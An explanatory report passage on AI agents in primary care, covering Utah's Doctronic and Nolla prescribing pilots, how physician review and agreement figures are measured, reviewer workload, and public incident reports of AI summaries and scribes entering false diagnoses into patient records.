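1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or the prescription label.
2. The software looks up the patient's latest prescription in Surescripts, a national database of what pharmacies have dispensed. If the dose has changed since the photographed label, the case goes to a doctor.
3. The AI asks why the patient takes the medicine, whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
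4. It then applies clinical guidelines, and either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor.
5. The pharmacist can see that an AI issued the renewal, and can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

The AI may not start a medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. At first it needs approval for each action, and it qualifies for more autonomy in phases. Nolla Health, whose app prescribes acne creams and gels to adults in Utah, has a similar schedule, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

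| Pilot | Physician approves first | Physician checks all prescriptions afterwards | Physician checks a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Next 500 patients, daily | Weekly |

This is a sensible way to introduce an agent, but the contract sets no score that the AI must reach before moving to the next phase. It only lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, including how often physicians agree with the AI. The first phase is also short, so even if none of the first 250 patients had a serious problem, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2%.

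The company describes the phases more loosely than the contract does. Fortune (2026) reports that doctors will review the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine, which would be stricter than the contract, and a 10% sample after that. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also reports 10% sampling in the second phase, when the contract requires review of every case. With 10% sampling, a patient with an unsuitable renewal would have a 90% chance of escaping review.

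### The first five months

In results Utah published in May 2026, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. The table applies these percentages to 1,000 requests, but Fierce Healthcare notes that the actual number of cases was small.

| The AI's decision | The physicians' view | Requests per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First physician wanted more information, second agreed with the AI | 43 |
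| Renew | Neither physician agreed | 22 |
| Pass to a physician | Physician considered this appropriate | 193 |
| Pass to a physician | Physician considered this overly cautious | 87 |

The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. Adding the cases where only the second physician agreed raises this to 97%, the figure supporters usually quote. The economics blog Marginal Revolution calls the results "very reasonable" in *Doc in a Box* (2026).

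The 97% figure could only be higher than the 91%, because a second physician reviewed a case only when the first had doubts. If second physicians had also reviewed the 655 renewals that the first physician accepted, and had wanted more information in 9% of them, both physicians would have agreed with the AI in about 83% of recommended renewals.

According to *Healthcare AI*, slides that the State of Utah prepared for its medical board, physicians agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. If so, the AI's decisions fall within the normal range of medical opinion, at least for doctors looking at the same information.

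### Why agreement isn't the same as safety

The main problem is that physicians judged the renewals from the same information the AI had gathered, mostly the patient's answers and a pharmacy record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what a pharmacy record can't reliably supply, including laboratory results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and letters from a recent hospital stay.

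A hypothetical 70-year-old man takes lisinopril for high blood pressure. A hospital blood test last month showed worsening kidney function and high potassium, both reasons for a doctor to reconsider the drug, but he doesn't know the results. He tells the AI that he feels fine, the pharmacy record shows regular refills, and the AI recommends renewal. A physician who sees the same answers and refill record agrees, so the pilot would count this as a success for the AI.

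In 9% of the renewals the AI recommended, the first physician withheld approval and wanted more information, such as laboratory results to confirm that renewal was appropriate, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. In most of these cases, the second physician considered the request unnecessary, and the case was then counted in the AI's favour.

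The physicians also worked for Doctronic. The state has begun an independent evaluation, which should help with that problem. The physicians were reviewing a recommendation that the AI had already made, and in experiments, clinicians in that position have often accepted wrong advice. To address this, reviewers would have to decide each case before seeing the AI's recommendation.

The lack of reported serious harm gives limited reassurance. About three months after launch, neither Doctronic nor the public had told the state of any serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had also rated the risk of cases where its physicians and its AI disagreed, none above "minor-to-moderate". But these ratings can't include a mistake that both made, like the lisinopril renewal. The patient's usual doctor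 might spot such a mistake, but the process in the contract ends at the pharmacy and doesn't include telling that doctor about the renewal.

A better test would follow patients for several months after a renewal and compare their laboratory results, blood pressure and hospital visits with those of similar patients who renewed through a clinic. Researchers could also submit invented requests that contain a reason to refuse, as in the experiments with flawed message drafts. Outside testers have already tried to misuse the system and found potential vulnerabilities. The state judged that the safeguards would largely protect typical users.

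### Physicians' objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension in a letter on 20 April, signed by 11 of its 14 members. They argued that at each refill a clinician must reassess the patient, adjust the dose if necessary and check for side effects and new drug interactions. Otherwise, they argued, patients can stay on outdated treatment for years. They also objected that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) that officials had in effect told members they had no say.

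The state refused to suspend the programme a day later. Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) points out that several medical professionals reviewed the plan before launch, and that a licensed physician was approving every renewal, so the programme was "already operating safely at the standard of care". This is a reasonable answer to a demand for immediate suspension, but it relies entirely on the physicians' approval, which will no longer be required if the pilot goes to plan. Nobody has measured how many unsuitable renewals those physicians would catch.

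Other critics focused on that later stage. The American College of Physicians (ACP) urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence shows they are safe and effective. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objected that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". Drug Topics (2026) published the complaint that the AI, unlike a pharmacist, can't measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants to renew lisinopril.

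The strongest case for the pilot is the comparison with ordinary care in the state's memorandum. In many practices, a covering clinician works through a queue of refill requests with little review of each patient's recent results. Most states also let pharmacists supply an emergency refill based only on the dispensing history. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and without an AI renewal they may run out of medicine. Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, also considers the access problems real and thinks the pilot deserves "thoughtful analysis". Mello mainly worries that the contract is unclear about who is responsible for injuries, and that the company could later expand the system with less scrutiny than it faced at the start.

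The memorandum describes the limits of its comparison. A doctor in an emergency department can examine the patient, and a pharmacist may know them. A full record also matters most when renewing prescriptions for chronic disease, because the right decision depends on how the patient has changed since the last prescription.

### What Utah has changed

The memorandum recommends against a firm requirement that Doctronic read the patient's health record before renewing a prescription, because this would exclude many people without a regular doctor. Instead, it recommends that Doctronic ask patients to share their record or have a free video visit, and note the reason if they decline.

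One of its arguments for this softer rule is that the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. The list doesn't fully support that, because it includes metformin and chlorthalidone. The memorandum itself notes that kidney function results matter for patients who take metformin. For chlorthalidone, a blood pressure medicine, it proposes a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at about 90 days.

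The proposed limits for other drugs show how much detail advance authorisation can require:

- Flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, would come off the list.
- Before renewing the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban or the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel, the AI would ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke, new painkillers and planned procedures. A "yes" to any of these would send the case to a physician.
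- Patients on those three drugs would also need current laboratory results on file, a physician visit at about 90 days and a physician's review twice a year after that.
- The AI could never renew a short course of steroids by itself.

The original contract already covered these drugs, and experts had reviewed the list before launch. The extra limits came after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards publicly raised concerns. The first set of limits written for an agent will probably miss some that are needed, which is a reason to have people approve each action while they identify the missing ones.

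The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. It wanted the malpractice clause removed and the cap lifted for renewals in the pilot. The slides for the medical board list new terms on liability, stronger requirements on health records, clearer processes for certain drugs and the removal of one drug.

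### Where the pilots stand

Doctronic was still in the first phase seven months after launch, Fierce Healthcare reported, although ABC News had reported in July that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. The agreement lasts twelve months from its signature, so the pilot needed an extension to run past late October 2026. Adam Oskowitz, a Doctronic founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians found 31% of its referrals overly cautious. Doing so safely requires knowing which referrals were unnecessary, and a physician without the patient's laboratory results can't always tell.

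The benefits are still unproven too. After three months the state had only anecdotes, such as patients who valued help in their own language or at night, because it had planned to measure benefits mostly in the later phases.

Utah is expanding the programme anyway. Nolla's pilot began in September and goes further than Doctronic's by issuing first prescriptions, though only for creams and gels from a fixed set of treatments. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations, but this figure has the same weaknesses as Doctronic's. The two companies' percentages also don't imply the same risk, because a mistake with an acne cream is likely to do less harm than one with a blood thinner. August AI will offer refills as well, but had not started by early October. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two of the state's large health systems,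 Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on. The state has also asked its medical board to help evaluate about 40 further proposals.

Federal law could still interfere. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and that Nolla's system may be a medical device that needs FDA review. Doctronic's executives wouldn't tell reporters whether they had sought the agency's permission. The FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

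### Blood pressure and heart disease

Some hospital leaders expect agents to change doses without a person involved, which is riskier than renewing an existing prescription. Paul Testa, chief medical information officer at NYU Langone Health in New York, considers high blood pressure a good candidate for this. In an article by Katie Adams, Testa says patients now take six to nine months to reach their target blood pressure, largely because each small change in medication requires another contact with the clinic. These changes follow established guidelines and depend on objective readings taken at home.

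Testa would also automate screening for diabetic eye disease, from the order to the referral. Only about 15% of eligible patients are now screened, and Testa thinks the rate could approach 100%. Testa's colleague Devin Mann adds that there will never be enough staff to provide all the counselling that guidelines recommend, so without an agent, patients would often get no care.

The insulin trial supports Testa's point about delay. But a home cuff measures only blood pressure. Common blood pressure drugs can affect the kidneys and potassium levels or make an older patient dizzy enough to fall, so an agent would need recent blood tests and a reliable way to ask about dizziness before raising a dose. The Utah board objected to automatic refills on the grounds that a clinician should reassess the patient each time, and that objection is stronger when the dose is going up.

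ARPA-H, a federal health research agency, has started a programme called ADVOCATE to build agents that manage cardiovascular disease. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, isn't opposed to AI that prescribes, but wants it to meet common standards comparable to the training and testing that doctors need for a licence. Utah is considering something similar, a "digital residency" that the state would monitor. Human residents also gain independence gradually, but their supervisors can examine the patient in person, while Doctronic's reviewers see only what the AI has collected.

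## Interviews, surveys and workload studies of who reviews in the care team

Doctronic's reviewers are physicians, but in an ordinary practice much of an agent's work would go first to a nurse, medical assistant or clerk. How well they can check it depends on their training and how much time they have.

### What each person may approve

Medical assistants measure blood pressure, prepare patients for the doctor and handle routine messages, usually without a clinical licence. Care coordinators arrange referrals and follow-up, and record staff file incoming letters and code the diagnoses in them. The table shows a typical American division of work, which varies with state law and employers' policies, especially for nurse practitioners and medical assistants.

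| Role | Can usually approve | Can usually only prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | Orders, prescriptions, diagnoses, treatment plans | Nothing in this table |
| Nurse practitioner or physician assistant | Most of the same, in some states under a physician's supervision | Whatever the state reserves for physicians |
| Registered nurse | Nursing advice, and tests that a standing order covers | Other orders and prescriptions |
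| Medical assistant | Appointments, and messages that need no clinical judgement | Orders and refills for someone else to sign |
| Care coordinator | Depends on any licence the person holds | Orders, and referrals that need a signature |
| Record staff | Filing and coding under the practice's rules | Diagnoses that a clinician has to interpret |

The record software enforces some of these limits. For example, it can stop a medical assistant from signing a prescription. But most staff can send portal messages, and the software can't reliably identify the ones that need a nurse's judgement.

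Many practices already let staff prepare orders. The physician Christine Sinsky told MDedge that nobody needs medical school to enter orders for flu shots or mammograms, yet primary care physicians spend an hour or more on order entry for every eight hours of visits. An agent could enter the orders, but the practice would still have to decide whether each order is right, which is harder. Using an agent might also remove an informal check, because a medical assistant who enters an order has often just spoken to the patient.

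### When an agent chooses the reviewer

A routing agent classifies each incoming message by category and urgency and sends it to a person or a shared queue. A second agent may then draft the reply. By then, the software has chosen the reviewer, but no person has read the message.

The invented patient's reply accepted the stool kit and mentioned her bleeding. The agent could label it a kit request and send it to the medical assistants, one of whom might confirm her address and approve the draft. The clinic would then have its human approval, but that assistant may never have learned that bleeding makes the kit the wrong test.

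Delegating inbox work to staff can be difficult even without AI. A physician interviewed for *Qualitative Verification of Machine Learning-Based Burnout Predictors in Primary Care Physicians* said that medical assistants don't always have the training to triage patients' messages, so most messages still end up with the physician. *Assessment of EHR Efficiency Tools and Resources Associated with Physician Time* compared 115 primary care physicians and found no significant difference in inbox time between those with and without message triage or shared queues. The busiest practices may have been the most likely to adopt these measures, which would hide a benefit.

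Better sorting of inbox messages would still help clinicians. *Inbox message prioritization and management approaches in primary care* describes interviews with 11 clinicians at MedStar Health, where staff could move urgent items into a priority section that most clinicians opened first. Six of the 11 did no other sorting, mainly for lack of time. An agent could show them a message about a dangerous problem hours earlier. But if it wrongly marked the message as routine, the message would wait, and whoever opened it might read it less carefully because of the label.

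Agents can also pass work to other agents with no person in between. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) cites research on medical agents that rarely invented facts when working alone. When the agents worked in sequence, the rate approached 14%, because early errors led later agents to make things up. A nurse who sees only the last agent's draft can't tell where a false statement came from.

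Adding a second reviewer helps less if each person relies on the other. Suppose a nurse and a doctor each miss two-thirds of errors, like the physicians in Biro and colleagues' experiment. If their misses were unrelated, 44% of errors would get past both. If the doctor assumed that the nurse had already checked, two-thirds would get through, as with the nurse alone.

### How much time reviewers have

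AJMC's *Patient Portal Messages Outpace Office Visits* (2026) reports that office visits per patient rose by 17% between 2020 and 2025, even as portal messages more than doubled.

Three studies counted everything in the inbox, including items that don't come from patients:

- University of Michigan's *Study finds family medicine physicians receive highest number of electronic in-basket messages* covers 295 primary care physicians in 2023. They received about 15 items for every hour of clinic, and those in family medicine received 17.
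- *Trends in Electronic Health Record Inbox Messaging During the COVID-19 Pandemic* found that primary care physicians in New England received 46 items a day by June 2021 and spent 25 minutes a day on them, or about 33 seconds each.
- Bessen, Tackett and colleagues (2025), in *Higher electronic health record burden among women physicians in academic ambulatory medicine*, studied Johns Hopkins physicians in 2022 and 2023. Those in internal medicine and rheumatology received 23 or 24 items on each day they logged in and spent 50 to 56 seconds on each.

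The Johns Hopkins physicians in those two specialties also spent about an hour per clinic day working in the record outside scheduled hours. The women spent 33 minutes per clinic day in the record before 7 am or after 7 pm, compared with 16 minutes for the men, so extra reviews might not fall evenly on them. Physicians in both specialties logged in on more than twice as many days as they held clinics, so an agent's proposals would often reach a doctor who wasn't in clinic that day.

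Estimates of total inbox time vary. EHRIntelligence's *Docs Add 1 Hour of Administrative Work for EHR Inbox Management* puts it at roughly an hour a day for primary care physicians, mostly outside scheduled hours.

### Whether an agent's reviews fit into the day

These figures allow a rough estimate. *Behavioral Phenotypes in Electronic Health Record Use by Primary Care Providers* studied 163 primary care physicians, who averaged 11.8 appointments per clinic day. The estimate therefore assumes that a physician sees 12 patients, that the agent prepares a summary, a message and an order for each, and that the physician reviews all 36 items. The last row uses the seven minutes that doctors in Shemtob and colleagues' study needed to read an unfamiliar record.

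| How the physician reviews | Time per patient | Time for 12 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Three items at 33 seconds each | 1 min 39 s | 20 min |
| Three items at 56 seconds each | 2 min 48 s | 34 min |
| Seven minutes reading the record, then one minute each for the message and the order | 9 min | 1 h 48 min |

Only the last method gives the physician a reasonable chance of finding the September message about bleeding. The Johns Hopkins physicians already spent six to eight minutes per appointment reviewing the record, so much of that time isn't new. The messages and orders would add 24 minutes.

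An agent may also work through patients who have no appointment. If it proposed one message and one order a year for each of 1,879 patients, that would be 17 items per working day, assuming a 220-day working year. At a minute each, the total new work would come to 41 minutes a day, on top of the existing inbox.

The estimate leaves out time for phone calls and corrections, so the real figure could easily be higher. It could be lower if nurses reviewed the messages or if the agent saved time elsewhere, though drafted replies have saved little time. Most schedules would have room for quick approvals but not for careful ones.

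### Protected time

Some health systems have started to schedule time for inbox work. *Surprisingly Helpful* (Lukela, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) describes general medicine clinics at the University of Michigan that began reserving one 20-minute slot for it in each half-day in April 2022. Two slots a day would almost cover the 41 minutes, but would leave no time for the messages they were meant for.

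A year later, 88% of the 74 physicians who answered a survey agreed that the slots had reduced their work outside regular hours, but the record's logs showed no such reduction. After-hours time was 21.5 hours a month for a full-time physician, compared with the 21.3 hours that the researchers' model predicted without the slots. Lukela and colleagues suggest that physicians felt better because they could deal with urgent messages promptly and had some control over their day.

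The logs may also undercount time. Lukela and colleagues note a concern that Epic's measure misses time when the user doesn't touch the keyboard for more than five seconds. A doctor reading a long letter could seem to be doing nothing. This matters for any clinic that uses logged seconds to judge how carefully people review.

*Protected Time for Electronic Health Record Work and Physician Productivity* found a modest benefit from reserving 20 to 30 minutes for this work in each half-day at a network in the western United States. Medical Economics' *Protected EHR time cuts after-hours work with little productivity loss, study finds* (2025) gives the results for 41 physicians with the reserved time and 89 without. After-hours work fell by nearly 25 minutes a week and work on days off by nearly 29, while billed work dipped at first and then began to recover. By the estimate, reviewing the agent's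 work would take more than three hours over a five-day week.

Clinicians don't always use blocked clinic time for its intended purpose. In *Addressing the Burden of Asynchronous Work to Promote Clinician Retention*, a programme blocked about 12.5% of clinic time, but visits fell by less than expected, perhaps because some clinicians saw patients in the blocked slots. Seeing fewer patients also doesn't reduce time in the record proportionally. *Changes In Primary Care Physicians' Electronic Health Record Patterns* (2026) followed 772 physicians who had reduced their visits. A year later, their visits were down 32.6% relative to other physicians', but their time in the record was down only 21.2%.

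### What people who build and use agents say

There is little research on AI in the everyday running of a practice, though interviews provide some of the missing evidence. *Artificial Intelligence in Outpatient Primary Care* (Iannone, Kaur and Johnson, 2025) found 61 studies published up to November 2024, only one of which was mainly about practice management.

Aránguiz Dias and colleagues interviewed 20 people in the United States between August and December 2025, including developers, people who install AI systems and clinicians who use them. Nearly all said that current clinical systems need continuing human oversight. One called them "0% autonomous", a description that also fits the first phase of Doctronic's pilot.

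One interviewee said that clinicians' work was shifting towards "chaperoning" the software, and that checking its output was probably a bigger bottleneck than generating it. Another thought that a moderate error rate might be tolerable in primary care, where clinicians can correct mistakes at follow-up, but not in an emergency room. That is reasonable for a mistake that somebody will see again, but follow-up doesn't help with a message that staff have already closed.

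The interviewees also disagreed about what "agentic" means. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues argue that this disagreement lets everyone place responsibility elsewhere. Developers call their products tools, the organisations that install them point to the vendor's promises, and clinicians remain liable.

For *Partners in Practice*, Agur Cohen, Heymann and Levkovich (2025) held four focus groups in Israel in late 2024 with 30 family practitioners, seven paediatricians and three developers. Participants wanted AI to be a "silent partner" that helps without distracting from the patient, and wanted the physician to make the final decision. They also hoped that software would prepare referrals and forms that needed only the physician's confirmation. This is hard to reconcile with physicians making the final decision, because a physician who only confirms may not be deciding much.

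Several participants feared that new systems would add to their work and complained that nobody had asked what they needed. One described pressure to agree with the software. A doctor who thought an AI-suggested scan was unnecessary might have to justify refusing it, which could feel like "defending my expertise against a machine".

Neither study can show how common these views are, because Aránguiz Dias and colleagues recruited some participants through referrals, and Agur Cohen and colleagues recruited through social media and digital health forums. The samples also included hardly any of the staff who would handle routed messages. The American study had one nurse practitioner and no medical assistants, and the Israeli groups were made up of doctors and developers.

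### Surveys of use, trust and training

The largest recent survey, the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), covers 1,692 US physicians in many specialties, who responded in January and February. Of these, 28% used AI chart summaries in their practice, up from 12% in 2024, and 19% used AI-drafted replies to patients, up from 9%. The survey also found that 88% were at least mildly concerned about losing skills, 92% wanted more education and training, and 85% wanted to be consulted about adopting AI or be responsible for it.

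Vendors' surveys report heavier use. Elation Health, which sells record software to primary care practices, found that 75% of surveyed clinicians used AI daily in fall 2026 (Pennic, 2026, *Elation Health Fall 2026 Primary Care AI Survey*). *Primary Care Doctors Daily AI Usage Hits 75 Percent* (Yesil, 2026) gives the mid-2025 figure as 45% and adds that 91% want direct control over AI-assisted clinical decisions. Elation Health's own 2025 announcement, *Elation Survey Finds Nearly 40% of Primary Care Physicians Use AI-powered Tools*, gives 39.3% of 291 physicians, so the two surveys may not have asked the same question. Doximity, an online network for physicians that also sells AI tools, found that more than 65% of physicians used AI daily or weekly at work (Hughes, 2026, *Physicians want compensation boost from AI productivity gains*).

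*AI in the NHS must support doctors* (Nazem, 2026) summarises a survey of 1,175 British doctors about digital care, run by the medical defence organisation MDDUS. Among those who thought digital care could harm their practice, 77% expected more work from follow-up queries and 74% were concerned about inaccurate AI advice. MDDUS defends doctors against claims, so it has an interest in stressing liability.

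Surveys are good evidence of what clinicians want and fear and whether they will tolerate a tool, but poor evidence of how much time they spend or save. In Elation Health's *Elation Survey* (2025), 61% of clinicians said that the company's AI saved them significant time, which the company put at over two hours a day. The ten physicians interviewed for *Physicians’ Experiences Using Secure Messaging for Diabetes Management* reported spending two to five hours a day on messages, far more than the time recorded in other physicians' logs. Each figure could be right for the clinicians who reported it, but neither is a sound basis for planning a clinic's staffing.

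Surveys are even weaker evidence of safety, as the physicians' trust ratings in Biro and colleagues' experiment showed. The 91% who want control over AI-assisted decisions may not be exercising it.

### What English practices have installed

In England, some practices already use software that files letters, routes requests and processes prescriptions. NHS England's *AI in General Practice* (2025) describes AI and simpler automation in the south-east region, based mainly on a survey of suppliers in mid-2025. Practices are supposed to obtain a clinical safety case from the manufacturer, with a log of the ways the product could harm patients. Some products must also be registered as medical devices.

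| Tool | Practices reported | Assurance expected | What suppliers provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing and summarising consultations | 222 | Safety case, at least Class I device | Varied widely by supplier |
| Filing and coding letters | 197 | Safety case | Safety case not consistently provided |
| Triage and routing | 136 | Safety case, probably Class IIa device | Device class seldom confirmed |
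| Processing prescriptions | 75 | Safety case | Safety case not consistently provided |
| Processing test results | 75 | Safety case | Safety case not consistently provided |

Suppliers gave information on only about 60% of the products, so actual use is probably higher. Some said they met all requirements but sent no documents. The gaps in the safety cases are worrying because tools that file letters or process prescriptions change the patient's record directly. One product, reported in 25 practices, is listed as "Automated Electronic Prescription Signing". A practice that uses it needs to know which prescriber is responsible for each signature and what rules the software follows.

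No regional health board had bought any of these products. Each practice, or small network of practices, chooses its own and is responsible for the safety checks. A supplier's hazard log may list checking by staff as a safeguard, but a practice that has never seen the log won't know which mistakes its staff are supposed to catch.

### Assigning approval within a team

A practice can begin by naming a reviewer for each type of action and deciding when that person must pass it on. The invented patient's clinic might use these rules:

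| What the agent produces | Named reviewer | Goes to someone else when |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment or screening reminder | Medical assistant | The patient has mentioned any symptom: to the nurse |
| Reply about a symptom | Registered nurse | The protocol doesn't cover it, or she may need care today: to the physician on duty |
| HbA1c order | Nurse, if a standing order covers it | An exception applies, such as a recent transfusion: to the physician |
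| New diagnosis from a scanned letter | Physician | The letter and the chart disagree: back to whoever wrote the letter |
| Routing of messages to non-clinical staff | Nurse, who reads a daily sample | The sample contains a symptom: to the physician on duty, and the clinic checks the rest |

The last row covers the agent's choice of reviewer, which nobody would otherwise approve. Each reviewer also needs a deputy for days off, so that the screening task doesn't wait for a nurse on leave. Urgent items need a deadline after which they move to the physician on duty.

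The clinic can work out how much protected time to schedule by counting the items each reviewer receives and timing a sample of careful reviews. If the schedule doesn't have room for that much time, the clinic can have the agent propose fewer actions or move some of them to a standing order. If the schedule stayed the same, reviewers would have to review faster or work more in the evening.

The log should show who approved, edited or rejected each item, and what that person checked. The next reviewer learns much more from "Nurse asked the patient about earlier colonoscopies" than from a tick beside the nurse's name, and two people are less likely to assume that the other one asked. If the software requires a reason only for rejections, approving will be easier than rejecting. The clinic could also ask for a short reason for a random sample of approvals.

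## Incident reports of AI errors that passed review

In the best-documented case of an AI error that got past review in primary care, the reviewer had noticed the error. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reported the case after seeing the patient's records. The patient was a healthy man in his mid-twenties in London:

1. He went to hospital with severe tonsillitis.
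2. At about that time, Annie, an AI tool from the company Anima Health, summarised a hospital document for his GP practice. The summary didn't mention tonsillitis. It gave him chest pain, "likely angina due to coronary artery disease", type 2 diabetes and a list of medicines with doses. The document supposedly came from "Health Hospital" at 456 Care Road, "Health City".
3. A medical summariser, a worker who turns incoming letters into record entries, spotted the mistake and began correcting it. The worker was then distracted and saved the original version.
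4. The man later received an invitation to diabetic eye screening, a regular check for people with diabetes. He decided it must be an administrative error.
5. The next day he had a routine blood test that he had already booked. The nurse asked about his diabetes, he said he didn't have it, and they looked through his notes together. He then requested his full record and found an entry "generated by Annie AI".

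Matthew Noble, a doctor who spoke for the NHS, called this a "one-off case of human error" at a practice that makes limited use of supervised AI. Noble said that Anima only suggests codes and a summary, and that a person reviews every document before filing it. Anima didn't answer Nolan's questions. The hospital's address looks like placeholder text, but Nolan doesn't explain how it got there.

Anima had registered Annie as a Class I medical device, the lowest-risk class. Nolan reports that a clinician must review the output of AI tools in this class before it enters a record. Medical summarisers usually have no clinical licence, so a person at the practice may have checked the output without this clinical review. In July 2025 Anima was seeking Class IIa registration, which requires certification by an outside body.

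### Where the error could have been stopped

The table lists each stage of the case with a suggested safeguard that might have worked there. The practice may already have had some of these safeguards.

| Stage | What happened | What might have stopped the error |
|---|---|---|
| Annie writes the summary | It contains an invented hospital and illnesses | Software checks the hospital against a list of real ones, and each diagnosis against the document |
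| The worker reads it | The worker notices the mistake | The screen highlights new long-term diagnoses and sends them to a clinician |
| The worker saves it | The uncorrected version enters the record | Software discards the original once editing begins, and lists the new diagnoses before saving |
| The entry stays in the record | The diagnosis remains until the blood test | A clinician checks each new diabetes diagnosis against test results |
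| The screening service invites him | A letter goes out | The letter explains whom to call if he doesn't have diabetes |

The first safeguard takes the least effort, because ordinary software can establish that no hospital has this name and postcode before anyone spends time on the summary, and the check needs no medical judgement. The last safeguard depends on the patient, who may not know his own diagnoses.

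Experiments on reviewers are least likely to reveal failures at the third stage. A practice that asked its staff how many errors they noticed would count these errors as caught. Suppose an AI tool makes 100 errors, and staff notice 95 but lose one correction in 20 when saving. About ten errors would enter the record, five that nobody noticed and about five whose corrections were lost.

### "Human error" and the approval screen

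Noble's explanation may be accurate, but it doesn't explain why one distraction was enough for the false summary to be saved. Designers can plan for interruptions, which happen all day in a GP practice. Noble's account implies that the worker could still save the false summary after starting to correct it. If so, another distracted worker could do the same. Another NHS worker told Nolan that such mistakes are "fairly inevitable" when an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries.

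To support calling the case a one-off, the practice would also have had to compare a sample of Annie's other summaries with the original documents. Nolan's account doesn't include such a comparison.

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, tells manufacturers to reduce risks through design first and to treat warnings as the weakest protection. This guidance, *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), covers AI scribes and similar voice tools but not document tools like Annie. It classes an agent that files its notes and orders tests without review as a medical device, but not a product that only summarises a consultation or suggests codes for a clinician to review.

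A review step can keep a voice product outside device regulation, although the guidance sets no standard for how well the review must work. The Royal College of Physicians, the professional body for hospital physicians, objects that responsibility falls on individual clinicians and hospital trusts. Critics in the BMJ's *AI scribes* add that doctors have no training in assessing these products. In September 2026, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare recommended that the MHRA give manufacturers guidance on human factors, meaning how design affects the mistakes people make. HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, welcomed this in *Our response to the National Commission recommendations*.

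Tim Cooper, a GP and clinical director at the scribe company Heidi, argues in Healthcare Today's *Logging the hazard* (2026) that the missing safeguard is training clinicians to read AI output critically, not regulation. Training might help reviewers notice more errors, though the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan still did worse when given flawed advice. Such training would have done little for the London patient, because the worker had already noticed the error.

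### Errors that patients found

For Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), the national patient watchdog commissioned a poll of 4,039 adults and collected 44 accounts from people who chose to share them. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes four of the errors that Healthwatch England has collected:

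- A test result read "null demyelination", but the scribe dropped "null". The patient was told they had demyelination, the nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis.
- A scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another that has a similar name.
- A summary left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medicine.
- A note recorded a doctor telling a patient to continue Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

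The doctor in the last case was well placed to catch the error because they had just held the conversation. The missing migraine instruction would have been harder to notice, as omissions usually are.

According to The Next Web, patients are often the ones who notice these errors. Healthwatch England reports "multiple stories" of patients finding errors that a professional had missed, but gives no rate. A rate can't be calculated from patients' stories, because patients seldom hear about errors that a clinician corrected before saving the note.

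Relying on patients to catch errors would also protect some better than others. One person who found a false diagnosis in a summary was a healthcare professional, and staff described the mistake as a typo. A patient with a communication disability found notes in the NHS app that didn't match what they had meant to say. Of the 2,795 people in the poll who had had a recent appointment, nearly 90% weren't aware of an AI scribe. Many of those appointments may not have involved one, but patients who don't know about a scribe have less reason to check its notes.

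Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether AI scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians. One patient found a clinic letter more accurate than earlier ones. Records also contained errors before AI. Pharmacy Business describes an earlier Healthwatch survey in which some patients found another person's information in their records. The main causes were inaccurate note-taking and poor links between services.

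NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* already requires the check that failed in these cases. It tells services to ensure that users approve a scribe's output before anyone acts on it. Services must also keep a hazard log, audit notes and review incidents, and they should analyse their monitoring data independently of the manufacturer.

### Few other public cases

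Few other cases from primary care are public, and most have less detail. Healthwatch England's *AI in NHS care* describes a patient who complained that a GP hadn't seen information entered into Anima's triage system, and who blamed the way AI summarised it. The review also mentions a case from the British Institute of Radiology in which an AI scribe stopped recording halfway through a consultation and made up the rest.

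*Lost in 'transcription'* (McDonald, 2026) is a teaching case written for the Australian insurer MDA National, which says its cases may be based on real ones. A doctor correctly treats a patient for a probable blood clot in her leg, but an AI scribe records the doctor's examination findings as things the patient reported. The patient later complains to the regulator, and the doctor has to rely on those notes. A signed note is poor evidence that anyone read it, since McDonald warns that notes in the record count as reviewed and approved whether or not the clinician checked them.

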